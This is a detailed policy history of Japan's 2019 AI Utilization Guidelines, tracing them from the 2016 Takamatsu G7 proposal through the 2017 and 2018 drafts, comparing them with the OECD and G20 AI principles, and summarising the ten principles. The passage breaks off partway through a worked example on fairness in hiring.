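# Japan's 2019 AI Utilization Guidelines and their ten principles

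## From a G7 proposal to draft principles for users, 2016–2018

The AI Utilization Guidelines (the Guidelines) are recommendations on the use of artificial intelligence. The Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference), an expert body that advises Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), published them on 9 August 2019. They consist of ten principles with a commentary on each. They are meant for users of AI in a broad sense, including companies that sell AI services to others, hospitals and banks that use AI in their own work, and individuals with a smart speaker at home. The Guidelines are soft law, meaning published norms that create no legal duty. In April 2024 MIC and the economy ministry merged them with two other documents into the AI Guidelines for Business.

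The ten principles for users grew out of a list of principles for developers that Japan put before the Group of Seven (G7) in 2016. The Conference wrote two drafts between that list and the final text. The Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions of 28 July 2017 (the 2017 draft) set out nine principles for developers. The Draft AI Utilization Principles of 17 July 2018 (the 2018 draft) contained the first version of the ten.

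MIC, whose responsibilities include telecommunications in Japan, approached AI through networks. Its term "AI networking" means linking AI systems to each other and to other systems over the internet or other networks. MIC's December 2017 slides, *ＡＩネットワーク化の推進* (2017), give everyday examples of the possible benefits and risks. An AI system could use data from sensors on roads and bridges to find a fault and send a robot to repair it, but if the system missed the fault, a bridge could collapse. An outside attack or a loss of control could also cause an accident. Because such services can cross borders, MIC wanted other countries in the discussion from the start.

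### The Takamatsu proposal

An earlier MIC study group laid the groundwork. It began in February 2016 under Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, and looked ahead to the 2040s. According to *事務局説明資料*, a later briefing paper by the Conference's secretariat, the group published an interim report on 15 April 2016, two weeks before the G7 ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) were to meet in Takamatsu.

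Press reports before the meeting made the plan sound strict. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (The Nation, 2016) reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The rules would probably require that people be able to stop an AI program in an emergency and correct its "wrong trains of thought".

The document MIC handed out in Takamatsu was milder. The one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* called for talks towards an international guideline for developers to take into account, modelled on the OECD's privacy and security guidelines. It listed eight principles, each with a line or two of explanation: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Transparency meant "ensuring the abilities to explain and verify the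 behaviors" of a networked AI system, and controllability meant ensuring that humans could control it.

The ministers met on 29 and 30 April, the first G7 meeting of ICT ministers in about 20 years, as MIC noted in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* (2016). Sanae Takaichi, then the MIC minister, presented the eight principles on the first day. Afterwards she told reporters that she had found general support for further discussion, according to The Japan Times (2016). The preface to a near-final text of the 2017 draft, *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), states that the G7 countries agreed to continue discussions, with the help of the OECD and other international organisations, towards a set of AI development principles and a commentary on them. In a presentation to the WSIS Forum, a United Nations gathering on the information society, Tsuchiya (2018) described the proposal as one for a non-regulatory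 and non-binding framework, to which the participating countries agreed. She added in a note that the paper containing the eight principles had been circulated before Takaichi made the proposal.

The ministers agreed to a process but did not adopt the eight principles. The three documents that came out of the meeting (a charter, a joint declaration and an annex on collaboration) covered the digitally connected world in general. Takaichi's account and the Conference's both come from the Japanese side, which had an interest in describing the agreement favorably. But even by these accounts, Japan left Takamatsu with only permission to write a draft.

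### Nine principles for developers

That was the job of the Conference, which MIC described in the *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) as a body of advisory experts on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues of AI networking. Sudo was again the chair. According to a timeline in the Conference's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), its first meeting was on 31 October 2016, and a public consultation on the main issues closed on 31 January 2017. A subcommittee worked on the principles themselves.

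The secretariat at first preferred not to define "AI" because AI researchers have many definitions and agree on none. Commenters objected that an undefined term would discourage ordinary software development. The Conference then supplied a two-step definition in its replies, *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. AI software is software that can change its own outputs or programs in the course of use, by learning from data, information or knowledge or by similar means. An AI system is any system with such software as a component, such as a robot or a cloud service. "AI" covers both. The 2018 draft uses the same definition, and the words "in the course of use" proved important.

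The finished text came out in July 2017 as part of the Conference's *報告書2017* (2017), its first annual report. A developer, in this text, is anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a provider who offers services over a network with a system of its own making. The nine principles ask the following of developers:

1. Collaboration: pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. This involves sharing relevant information, following international standards, opening up interfaces and protocols, and licensing essential patents on fair terms.
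2. Transparency: pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments, within reason for the technology and its use. The Conference did not have the disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data in mind.
3. Controllability: pay attention to whether the system remains under control.
4. Safety: take care that the system does not harm the life, body or property of users or third parties through actuators (the parts with which a machine moves things) or similar devices. Where a system makes judgments about people's safety, developers should try to explain the thinking behind its design.
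5. Security: test the system's security beforehand and build protection in throughout development.
6. Privacy: assess the risk of privacy infringement beforehand and, again, build in protection as development goes on.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Developers should try to prevent unfair discrimination that stems from prejudice in the training data, and have regard to international human rights law and humanitarian law.
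8. User assistance: take care that the system supports its users and gives them a chance to choose, with timely information, a manageable interface and some help for socially vulnerable people.
9. Accountability: give users information about the system's technical characteristics, listen to stakeholders, and cooperate with the providers who build services on the system.

Collaboration is the only principle that was not on the Takamatsu list, but the verbs had changed. The 2016 paper referred to "ensuring" transparency, security and controllability, whereas the 2017 draft has developers pay attention to them. Much of the commentary adds that developers need do only what is possible given the characteristics of the technology they have chosen. At a subcommittee meeting on 16 February 2017, recorded in *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第３回 議事概要* (2017), the member Kurosaka called this qualification very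 important and wanted it kept. Kurihara thought it made the text easier for developers to accept, but pointed out that "as far as possible" has no fixed meaning and that people would have to settle one by discussion. Itakura warned that the English phrase "technically feasible" also appears in the European Union's data protection regulation, and that foreign readers would probably give it the same meaning here.

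Controllability is the principle that later changed most. The 2016 paper referred to control by humans. Under the 2017 commentary, developers should try to verify and validate controllability in advance, and should consider how effectively humans "or other trusted AI" (信頼できる他のAI) can supervise the system and deal with problems. Elsewhere, the Conference's report defines supervision of one AI system by another as monitoring and warning, and control as stopping the other system, cutting it off from the network, or repairing it. The report lists these among technologies whose development the Conference wanted to promote, which suggests that the Conference did not consider them ready.

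One commenter doubted that anyone could be sure of stopping an AI system safely, and proposed replacing the principle of controllability with one about making the remaining risk acceptable to society. The Conference replied that none of the principles was a standard to meet. It said developers should pay attention to controllability, do what the technology allows, and then account for what they had done, including the limits of their control. This answers the complaint that the principle is unrealistic, but it also weakens the principle, because a developer who has tried and failed to make a system reliably stoppable, and openly admits it, would seem to have largely complied.

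The Conference also limited the whole text to AI systems that can connect to a network, and only from the stage at which developers work on them while connected. It excluded development in closed settings, such as a laboratory or a sufficiently secure sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), citing academic freedom and the scale of the likely effect on society. The sandbox was a late addition for developers who do their research in the cloud and had asked for an exemption for networks closed off by software rather than physically. Coverage therefore depends on whether a system is exposed to a network, regardless of how capable it is.

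### The objection from Preferred Networks

Several companies took part, including Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第２回 議事概要* (2016) shows that its chief strategy officer, Hiroshi Maruyama, stood in for its representative at the full Conference in December 2016. Maruyama was also a member of the drafting subcommittee in his own right. The secretariat announced at the meeting of 16 February 2017 that he had asked to leave the subcommittee.

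The minutes give no reason for Maruyama's request, and the two pieces of evidence that come closest to explaining it do not mention the request. A protest would fit the mood of the meeting, but the evidence for that mood comes from other people. Kuze found the text still too strict even after some loosening, and Nakanishi traced the strictness of some principles to the OECD guidelines that had served as a model. Sugihara, who spoke from a company's standpoint, did not want conservative or arbitrary principles. Hori, the subcommittee's technical adviser, answered the worry about competitiveness by arguing that if Japan had no AI governance at all, its firms might be unable to do business in America or Europe.

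At the subcommittee's first meeting, on 8 November 2016, Maruyama said that development and operation are inseparable in machine learning, so guidelines for developing AI and guidelines for using it would be better as one document (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第１回 議事概要*, 2016). The subcommittee went on to write guidelines for developers alone, though nothing shows that he left for that reason.

The other piece is a company document from fifteen months after his departure. On 7 May 2018 Preferred Networks submitted *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion for a different body, the Cabinet Office's council on social principles for human-centric AI. The company argued that people use "AI" to mean at least three things. Some mean general-purpose AI that could solve unfamiliar problems flexibly and creatively. The company regarded this as a hypothesis with no technical path in sight in 2018, and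 feared that debates based on fiction would distract from realistic risks. Others mean information systems in general. Still others mean systems that apply statistical machine learning, including deep learning, which the company saw as a new way of building software that needed its own engineering discipline and discussion among people who understood it. The risks, the benefits and the right strategy for Japan differ among the three, so the company argued that applying conclusions about one to another would mean either losing benefits or overlooking risks that deserve attention.

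Preferred Networks cited the 2017 draft as an example of using "AI" to mean information systems in general. It pointed out that software that learns from data and changes its outputs during use is everywhere. A Japanese input program, which turns phonetic script into characters, reorders its suggestions based on the user's past choices. Online shops and social networks adjust to each visitor's tastes. Preferred Networks argued that if the Conference meant to cover all such software, it should drop the ambiguous word "AI" and write principles for information systems.

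The Conference had built several safeguards into the 2017 draft. It was soft law, meant to be neutral between technologies, to put no excessive burden on developers, and to be revised as the technology changed. During the consultation, the Conference also dropped an idea for third-party certification after a commenter warned that it would inhibit developers. These were real concessions on the burden developers would face, but Preferred Networks had objected to what the principles covered, and the safeguards did little about that. Technological neutrality, if anything, made the problem worse for the company, because it required a single text for technologies that the company wanted people to discuss separately.

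When commenters asked the Conference to limit the text's scope to AI with certain functions, it answered that even a narrow system can have wide effects once it works together with others online. In a later round of replies, *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, it responded to the objection that general-purpose AI was too remote to include. It explained that it mainly had specialised AI in mind but wanted a text that would keep up with rapid change.

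The company seems to have the better case on the definition. An input program does literally meet it, and because the definition covers almost everything, only the qualifications in the commentary narrow it. It is less clear that separate discussions would have been better. A bank's screening model and a chat program may well need different engineering, but the people affected by either have much the same interest in an explanation.

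Maruyama still took part in government work on AI principles. The Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018) lists him in December 2018 as a member of the council to which his company had written, again with Sudo in the chair. His membership suggests that he did not reject such principles altogether. Why he left the subcommittee remains unknown.

### From developers to users

The Conference was already considering a second document, on the use of AI, before it finished the first. A commenter in the winter of 2016–17 had argued that developers alone could not contain the risks, and the Conference promised to look at what users should do. At the February meeting, the member Jitsuzumi urged it to announce guidelines for users prominently, as a message from Japan to the rest of the world. Many of the open problems in the July 2017 report also concerned use, such as how far a doctor or a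 personnel department may leave a decision to an AI system, or who is responsible for an accident with a self-driving car.

The Conference's own reason, given in the *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), follows from its definition of AI. If a system's outputs or programs can keep changing through learning after release, the system used in a bank or a clinic may differ from the one its developer tested. Its behaviour then depends partly on the people who run it, supply its data and decide when to update it. Maruyama had made a very similar point in November 2016. The Conference accepted that development and use overlap, but it responded with a companion text rather than a single text covering both.

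The 2017 draft had put end users under one heading with providers who pass on services developed by others. One commenter wanted guidelines for businesses only, with consumers left to the market. The Conference answered that it would take account of the different kinds of user, and the 2018 draft distinguishes them at length. It defines an AI service provider as someone who supplies AI services to others as a business, or who supplies updates and further training for AI systems. An end user uses AI without supplying it to others, and is either a business user or a consumer user.

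Loan screening is one of the worked examples. A company develops a screening system, sells it to a bank, and continues to supply updates and additional training. The company is the developer, and because it keeps supplying these, it is also an AI service provider. The bank uses the system to decide on applications, so it is an end user, specifically a business user. The loan applicant does not use the system and receives only the bank's decision. The Conference coined the term "indirect user" for people in this position. A patient whose doctor consults a medical AI service in the cloud is also an indirect user.

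Besides users, there are two further groups. Data providers supply data that other people's AI systems learn from. Third parties are people whose rights or interests suffer from someone else's use of AI, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi or a visitor whose privacy is at stake in a friend's home with a smart speaker. The 2018 draft uses these categories to assign tasks to users and data providers, and treats applicants, patients and pedestrians as people to protect. One person or firm can belong to several groups at once.

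The Conference considered the scheme incomplete and marked all its names as tentative. Some members wanted to distinguish people who know they are using AI from those who do not, or users who can adjust a system's inputs and outputs from those who cannot. Others asked for attention to children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

The change of addressee also rearranged the principles. The table follows each of the nine into the 2018 draft.

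| 2017 draft (for developers) | 2018 draft (for users) |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Collaboration |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Controllability | No heading of its own; loss of control is a point under collaboration |
| Safety | Safety |
| Security | Security |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Ethics | Human dignity and individual autonomy; fairness |
| User assistance | No heading of its own |
| Accountability | Accountability |
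| (none) | Proper utilization |
| (none) | Data quality |

Most of these changes are unsurprising. Proper utilization, which means using AI within a suitable scope and dividing work suitably between people and machines, makes little sense as an instruction to a developer. Data quality gained a heading once users and data providers could affect what a system learns. Fairness, previously a comment on biased training data under ethics, became a separate principle. User assistance was a duty developers owed to users, which is presumably why it was dropped from a text for users.

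The 2017 draft treated controllability as a property for developers to test for in advance. In 2018, under collaboration, the Conference asked users to bear in mind that connecting their AI systems with others might cause or amplify risks, such as loss of control. It kept part of the older idea under proper utilization, in questions about when a human should decide whether to follow an AI system's judgment and what to watch for when a machine hands over to a human operator. The 2018 text has no counterpart to the 2017 provision that allowed supervision by other trusted AI systems as an alternative to supervision by people.

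## Japan's drafts and the OECD and G20 principles, 2016–June 2019

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. Ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, agreed on the G20 AI Principles at their meeting of 8–9 June. The Conference published the final Guidelines on 9 August, too late to shape either text. Any Japanese influence must have come through the 2017 and 2018 drafts and the officials and professors who presented them abroad.

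### From Takamatsu to Paris and Montreal

After the Takamatsu meeting, Japan hoped that the OECD would issue the principles. In a paper from the winter of 2016–17, the Conference's secretariat planned the developers' guidelines as part of an OECD Council Recommendation, a legally non-binding standard that member governments adopt together. The principles would go into an annex, and the main document would contain advice to governments and international bodies. The secretariat also proposed a short explanation under each principle, as in the OECD's guidelines on security and on cryptography.

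The OECD dates its work on AI to 2016, when it held a Technology Foresight Forum. According to the secretariat's schedule, the forum took place on 17 November, more than six months after Takamatsu. A larger conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", followed in Paris on 26–27 October 2017. The secretariat had planned to host a forum jointly with the OECD that year, and the Paris conference was apparently the result. However, *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018) names only the OECD as organiser.

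In December 2017 MIC and the OECD organised a panel under the same title at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Karine Perset, an economist at the OECD, said there that the OECD had started an international dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership. This is good evidence of Japan's leading role because it comes from the OECD's side. Perset may have been generous because she was sharing a platform with an MIC vice-minister, but she had no obvious need to mention leadership. She credited Japan only with starting a dialogue. The OECD had no principles yet, and according to Saez, Perset said only that it might work on a high-level, non-binding framework.

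The G7 also continued to discuss AI. Its ICT and industry ministers, meeting in Italy in September 2017, declared that they shared a "vision of human-centric A.I." and called for everyone with a stake in it to exchange views. In March 2018 the G7 innovation ministers agreed to hold a conference on AI with companies, researchers and consumer groups, which Canada hosted in Montreal on 6 December. Japan and Canada ran the session on accountability, according to the Conference's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), a draft of its annual report. Hori, who had been technical adviser to the subcommittee that produced the 2017 draft, was one of the session's chairs. Participants asked for ways to connect abstract principles to concrete measures, and warned against trusting AI too much or too little. By then the OECD had taken over writing principles, and its experts had been meeting since September.

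### The OECD's expert group

In May 2018, the OECD's committee on digital economy policy decided to form a group of experts, known as AIGO, to work out principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage its adoption. AIGO met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD lists 55 members, two of them from Japan: Osamu Sudo, the Conference's chair, and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who led the working group that was turning the 2018 draft into the Guidelines. An official from the MIC institute that served as the Conference's secretariat also contributed but was not a member.

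Japan had just two of the 55 seats on AIGO, but only South Korea and the United States had larger national delegations. The Japanese members brought two finished sets of principles, which few of the others can have had, but neither member held a leading position. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired AIGO and the committee that would turn its conclusions into a draft Recommendation. Experts from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France moderated AIGO's two subgroups, one on the definition of AI and the other on the life cycle of AI systems.

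On 1 February 2019, eight days before AIGO's last meeting, members of Hirano's working group also met a representative of the OECD secretariat in Tokyo to discuss AIGO's draft conclusions. The Conference counts this workshop among its contributions to the Recommendation. The workshop is Japan's most specific recorded opportunity to influence the text, since the Japanese side could comment on a nearly finished draft, but the Conference does not identify any passage that changed as a result.

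### MIC's claim and the evidence for it

In the preface to the Guidelines, the Conference claims that Japanese experts contributed greatly to the original draft of the Recommendation by telling AIGO about the content of the Japanese texts and the debates behind them. It says that the Recommendation is therefore consistent with those texts, and that a broad international consensus on AI principles was emerging because Japan had led the discussion.

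The experts may well have presented the drafts, as this was an obvious thing to do, but the dates fit badly for one of the three texts that the Conference names. Besides the 2017 and 2018 drafts, it lists the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which came from the Cabinet Office's council, also under Sudo. The government adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019, after AIGO had finished on 9 February and the OECD's committee had approved the draft Recommendation at a meeting on 14–15 March. At most, the experts can have shown AIGO an earlier version, such as the one the council released for public comment in late December 2018.

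The OECD's history of the Recommendation does not mention any Japanese draft. It attributes the text to a "broad range of sources" and to the work of AIGO's members. The committee used AIGO's final document for its own draft, in consultation with other OECD bodies. The abstract of *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD's paper on AIGO's deliberations, likewise says only that AIGO's work informed the draft. These omissions are weak evidence against a Japanese contribution, because the OECD does not credit any other country's text either, but they mean that only Japanese sources support the claim of a great contribution. Some Japanese sources also made a weaker claim. Two days after the adoption, the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD wrote only that Japan had actively supported the study of AI at the OECD since 2016.

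AIGO's other members could bring their own texts and views to the group, just as the Japanese members did. Two members came from the European Commission, whose High-Level Expert Group published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, while AIGO was still at work. The final European version appeared on 8 April 2019, too late for AIGO. Another member was the managing director of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, which had issued the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document on the ethics of autonomous systems, in December 2017. Marc Rotenberg, also a member, ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group. An organisation founded by that group proposed twelve guidelines for AI in October 2018. Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind, OpenAI and several trade union bodies were also represented.

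### Five principles and ten

The first part of the Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, and the second contains five recommendations to governments. The table compares the ten principles of the 2018 draft with the OECD's 2019 text.

| 2018 draft | OECD Recommendation, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Proper utilization | Partly under human-centred values and fairness |
| Data quality | No principle of its own |
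| Collaboration | No counterpart |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| No counterpart | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
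| No counterpart | Five recommendations to governments |

Seven of the ten Japanese principles have a clear match, so the Conference is right that the texts are broadly consistent. The match is closest on transparency, where both texts call for explanations of a system's decisions. The OECD text also calls for giving people harmed by a system enough information to challenge the result.

The Japanese principle of collaboration concerns connections between AI systems, while the OECD's similar-sounding recommendation on international co-operation concerns governments. The OECD's principle of inclusive growth is that AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment. That principle would be a poor fit for the sort of user the Conference had in mind, such as a bank that has bought a screening system. The five recommendations to governments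 cover investment in research, the digital infrastructure and data that AI needs, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and co-operation between countries.

The overlap between Japan's drafts and the OECD principles is weak evidence of influence, because much the same principles appeared in many places at the time. Transparency and accountability are among the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and the IEEE's eight general principles, and both also appear in a declaration that the world's data protection commissioners adopted in October 2018. The OECD would very probably have included them even if Japan had never written a draft.

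The two sets of principles also have a common source in the OECD's older guidelines. The Conference's secretariat had studied those guidelines closely, and the ones on privacy already contained principles on data quality, security safeguards, openness and accountability. Where the Recommendation resembles the Japanese drafts, the OECD may therefore have been following its own earlier work rather than Japan's.

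Better evidence would be a distinctive feature of the Japanese drafts that reappeared in the Recommendation. The Conference had put collaboration first among its nine principles of 2017, but the OECD has no similar principle. The OECD also did not adopt the division of users into service providers, business users and consumers. It addresses "AI actors", a single category covering those who build AI systems and those who deploy or operate them, and asks each to act according to their role. This is closer to the single document Maruyama had wanted in 2016 than to the pair of texts the Conference wrote.

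The definition of AI is perhaps the most telling case. The Conference's definition of AI turned on software that changes in the course of use, and this was also the first reason it gave for writing principles for users. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, partly in order to reflect that some AI systems continue to evolve after deployment. If the Japanese drafts had had a strong effect on the wording, one would expect this idea to have been there from the start. (In May 2024 the OECD revised the rest of the Recommendation, adding among other things passages on misinformation and on people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.)

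The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the preface. Japan helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda, and Perset's remark confirms this from the OECD's side. Japanese experts then had a fair chance to be heard. They may have changed the content of the five principles, but nobody has shown that they did, and the principles lack the features that would have indicated a Japanese origin.

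### The G20 AI Principles

Japan's part in the G20 text is easier to establish, because it held the G20 presidency in 2019 and so hosted and chaired the meetings. At a preparatory conference on 10 May, Sudo moderated a panel on human-centric AI with directors from the OECD and UNESCO and a vice-president of Google. He also presented the Social Principles and the work on the Guidelines. The trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8–9 June and annexed the G20 AI Principles to their statement. The leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit later that month.

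The wording of the G20 principles, however, came from the OECD. The Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) and the OECD's own history both describe the principles as "drawn from" the Recommendation. Any influence of the Japanese drafts on their content would therefore have had to come through AIGO first, and that influence is uncertain.

As G20 chair, Japan could bring the Recommendation to a wider audience. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries had signed up to it in May, but the G20 also includes China and India, which had not. It is hard to say how much of this was Japan's own initiative. Public Finance Focus' *AI 'must put people first'* (2019) reported that the Recommendation was already due to come up at the summit in Japan when the OECD adopted it.

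### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The Cabinet Office's council had begun its work in May 2018 as a joint project of six ministries and agencies, MIC among them. One of its purposes was to supply material for the G7 and the OECD. The result, the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, starts from three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow:

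1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe fundamental rights, and people should decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy protection: the use of personal data must not infringe a person's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. Ensuring security: society should weigh benefits against risks and avoid depending on a single AI system or a few.
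5. Fair competition: no country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: people should be free from unjustified discrimination and receive explanations suited to the case.
7. Innovation: universities, companies and government should work together across borders, and government should remove regulatory obstacles.

These principles are addressed to society as a whole, especially legislators and public administration, so they cover some topics that the 2018 draft left out. The education principle corresponds to the OECD's recommendation on skills, and the innovation principle to its recommendations on research and the policy environment. Comparing the OECD's text with the 2018 draft alone understates how much the Japanese and OECD positions had in common by the spring of 2019. But the council also cites the European expert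 group's draft of December 2018 in its discussion of how to define AI, so Japan was taking ideas from abroad as well as contributing them.

The council defined AI differently from the Conference. It declined to single out any technology and treated AI as "highly complex information systems in general". Preferred Networks had complained a year earlier that the 2017 draft in effect covered all such systems, and the council now stated that scope openly.

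The council asked developers and businesses to establish and comply with their own principles, in line with the Social Principles. It also hoped for an early, non-binding international consensus on what such principles should contain. In March 2019, a company that wanted to follow this advice had seven broad principles for society and little practical instruction. The Conference designed the Guidelines to fill that gap, as a reference for businesses drawing up their own principles.

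## The August 2019 Guidelines and what each principle asks

Under the Guidelines, a company first picks the principles that matter for its field, its purpose and the social context in which it will use AI. The Conference did not expect anyone to follow all ten in every case. The company then reads the commentary on the principles it picked and decides which measures to take and how far to take them. An annex of about 50 pages gives examples of measures. The Conference "expects" service providers, business users and data providers to take these measures, but calls the corresponding steps for consumers only "desirable".

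Each principle has one to four points, which the Conference ties to phases of use. A company that runs its own AI system goes through planning, building the AI software, putting it into a larger system, deployment, and operation. Someone who only uses a finished system has two phases, before use and during use. For a self-driving car, the Conference places the fail-safe at the stage of building the system and the duty to explain an accident in operation.

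The Guidelines keep the 2017 definition of AI, which is based on software that changes during use, and again apply only to systems that can connect to a network. In a footnote, the Conference adds that the definition can also cover future autonomous AI and artificial general intelligence if they change through learning.

It is less clear whether the definition covers some ordinary systems. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, pointed out in the Conference's public consultation that a trained model inside a device may never change during use, and so might not count as AI. The final definition does not settle this. A bank whose loan-screening model no longer changes could argue that the Guidelines do not apply to it, although its applicants would face much the same risks as they would with a model that keeps changing.

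| Principle | Addressed to | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proper utilization | All users | Use AI within a proper scope and divide work properly between people and machines |
| 2. Data quality | All users, data providers | Pay attention to the quality of data for learning |
| 3. Collaboration | Service providers, business users, data providers; all users as regards network risks | Pay attention to how AI systems work together |
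| 4. Safety | All users | Take care not to harm life, body or property |
| 5. Security | All users, data providers | Pay attention to security |
| 6. Privacy | All users, data providers | Take care not to infringe anyone's privacy |
| 7. Human dignity and individual autonomy | All users | Respect both |
| 8. Fairness | Service providers, business users, data providers | Watch for bias and avoid unfair discrimination |
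| 9. Transparency | Service providers, business users | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| 10. Accountability | All users | Try to be accountable to stakeholders |

### Proper utilization and human intervention

Where it is necessary and possible, the Conference expects service providers and business users to have a person decide whether and how to use an AI system's judgment. It suggests five criteria for deciding when this is necessary:

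- the rights and interests at stake for the people affected, and what those people want
- how reliable the AI system's judgment is compared with a person's
- how much time a person would have to decide
- the ability one can expect of the user who makes the decision
- how much protection the matter needs, for example whether a person handles applications individually or an AI system handles them in bulk

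The first four come from the 2018 draft. The criteria can conflict, and the Conference does not rank them. An automatic brake, for example, protects lives but leaves a person no time to decide. The Japanese Bankers Association asked for more specific tests, such as whether the end user might lose money or have an application refused, but the final list remained general.

The Conference also recognised that a person with the final say may in practice be unable to disagree with the machine. It suggested deciding in advance which items the person must judge, with the help of explanations from the AI system. A footnote recommends considering a double check by a second AI system, or small changes to the inputs to see how the output changes. The double check partly revives the 2017 idea of supervision by other trusted AI, but here it supports a human decision rather than replacing it.

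If a machine will hand over control to a human operator under certain conditions, the parties must be clear beforehand about who is responsible before, during and after the handover. The service provider should explain the conditions and train the operator.

Service providers should also supply updates and warn of their side effects. For example, an update to one household appliance might make it conflict with the robot that coordinates the others. If a system could endanger people, the provider may need to check that a customer is reliable before supplying it, and later check the logs for misuse.

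### Data quality and collaboration

For data quality, the Conference suggests checking where data came from, leaving out examples that even people cannot classify, and recording how the data were prepared. Because a system can get worse in use, the company should set a minimum accuracy in advance and retrain the system if its accuracy falls below that. Accuracy here includes whether the system produces violent language or hate speech. The company sets the minimum itself, taking into account how serious and frequent violations of people's rights could be and the cost of maintaining accuracy.

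Collaboration involves following common standards for data formats and connections. It also covers the risks of AI networking. Besides loss of control, the annex lists seven:

- One company's failure spreads through the whole system.
- AI systems fail to coordinate with each other.
- Their interactions become too complex for anyone to verify a decision.
- A few AI systems gain so much influence that their judgments put companies or individuals at a disadvantage.
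- Many AI systems make the same decision, so that competition and control in a market stop working.
- Information from different fields collects in one central AI system and privacy suffers.
- An AI system does something unexpected.

The fifth risk was not in the 2018 draft. In the consultation, an individual warned of a similar danger, that many identical systems could react to the same data at the same time, and proposed legal limits on the number and share of such systems in each field. The Conference recommends much lighter measures: analysing the risks, sharing the analysis with the partners whose systems are involved, preparing countermeasures and informing consumers.

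### Safety, security and privacy

The Conference recommends fail-safes for AI that could injure people or damage property. The system as a whole should stay safe even if the AI in it behaves unexpectedly. If nobody can guarantee that the AI is safe by itself, a separate system without AI can provide the protection while people gain experience with the AI.

The company should also plan what to do after harm occurs. The first steps are to return the system to an earlier state or switch to a substitute, stop it with a kill switch, and disconnect it from the network. The Conference adds "where possible" to the last two. The next steps are compensation, for which the company may take out insurance, and, in serious cases, an investigation by a third-party body. JEITA had asked for something closer to the emergency stop on a machine tool, which staff on the spot can use on their own judgment. The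 Conference's version is weaker because "where possible" allows for the company having built a system that it cannot stop.

The same steps apply to security breaches. Users should take precautions that are reasonable by the standards of the time and keep in mind some weaknesses of trained models. An attacker may fool a model with changes to the input too small for a person to notice, corrupt it with mislabelled data, copy it, or reconstruct its training data.

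Under the privacy principle, the Conference recommends technical barriers that prevent an AI system from passing personal data to a third party without the person's consent. If private information has already spread, the company should ask whoever holds it to delete it. Consumers should not confide secrets to a pet robot out of excessive empathy. JEITA wanted this last recommendation deleted as too specific, but it stayed. Compliance with Japan's personal information protection law is a precondition, so the voluntary privacy measures add to legal duties.

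### Human dignity and individual autonomy

This principle covers manipulation of people's decisions and feelings, and excessive dependence on AI. The Conference does not treat all influence as harmful, since AI can also nudge people towards sensible choices. It suggests warnings when a service begins, measures by the system's developers, and education about the risks. These measures are modest, particularly the warning, which relies mostly on the person whose judgment is at risk to protect themselves.

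The Guidelines ask companies that link AI to the human brain or body to consult the debate in bioethics, especially if they aim to enhance people's abilities beyond normal health. Companies that use AI for profiling are asked to consider how a profile could harm its subject. The profile may be wrong, reduce a person to a few traits, or apply a negative judgment of a group to each member. It may also identify someone who was anonymous. The 2018 draft put profiling under privacy. Moving it to the principle of human dignity and individual autonomy fits these harms better, because several of them could occur even if all the data had been collected with consent.

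### Fairness and the hiring example

The Conference asks companies to check whether their data represent the population and whether the people who label the data introduce their own prejudices. A learning algorithm can also favour the majority. To counter this, a company should name the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, choose a fairness criterion, and build it into the algorithm as a constraint.

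The annex lists several criteria for fairness. "Unawareness" means removing the sensitive attribute from the data, though other items may still reveal it. "Demographic parity" means the same rate of favourable predictions for each group, and "equalized odds" means the same error rates for each group. Other criteria apply to individuals, such as giving similar people similar predictions.

A hiring example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. For simplicity, assume the actual hiring data match these numbers exactly.

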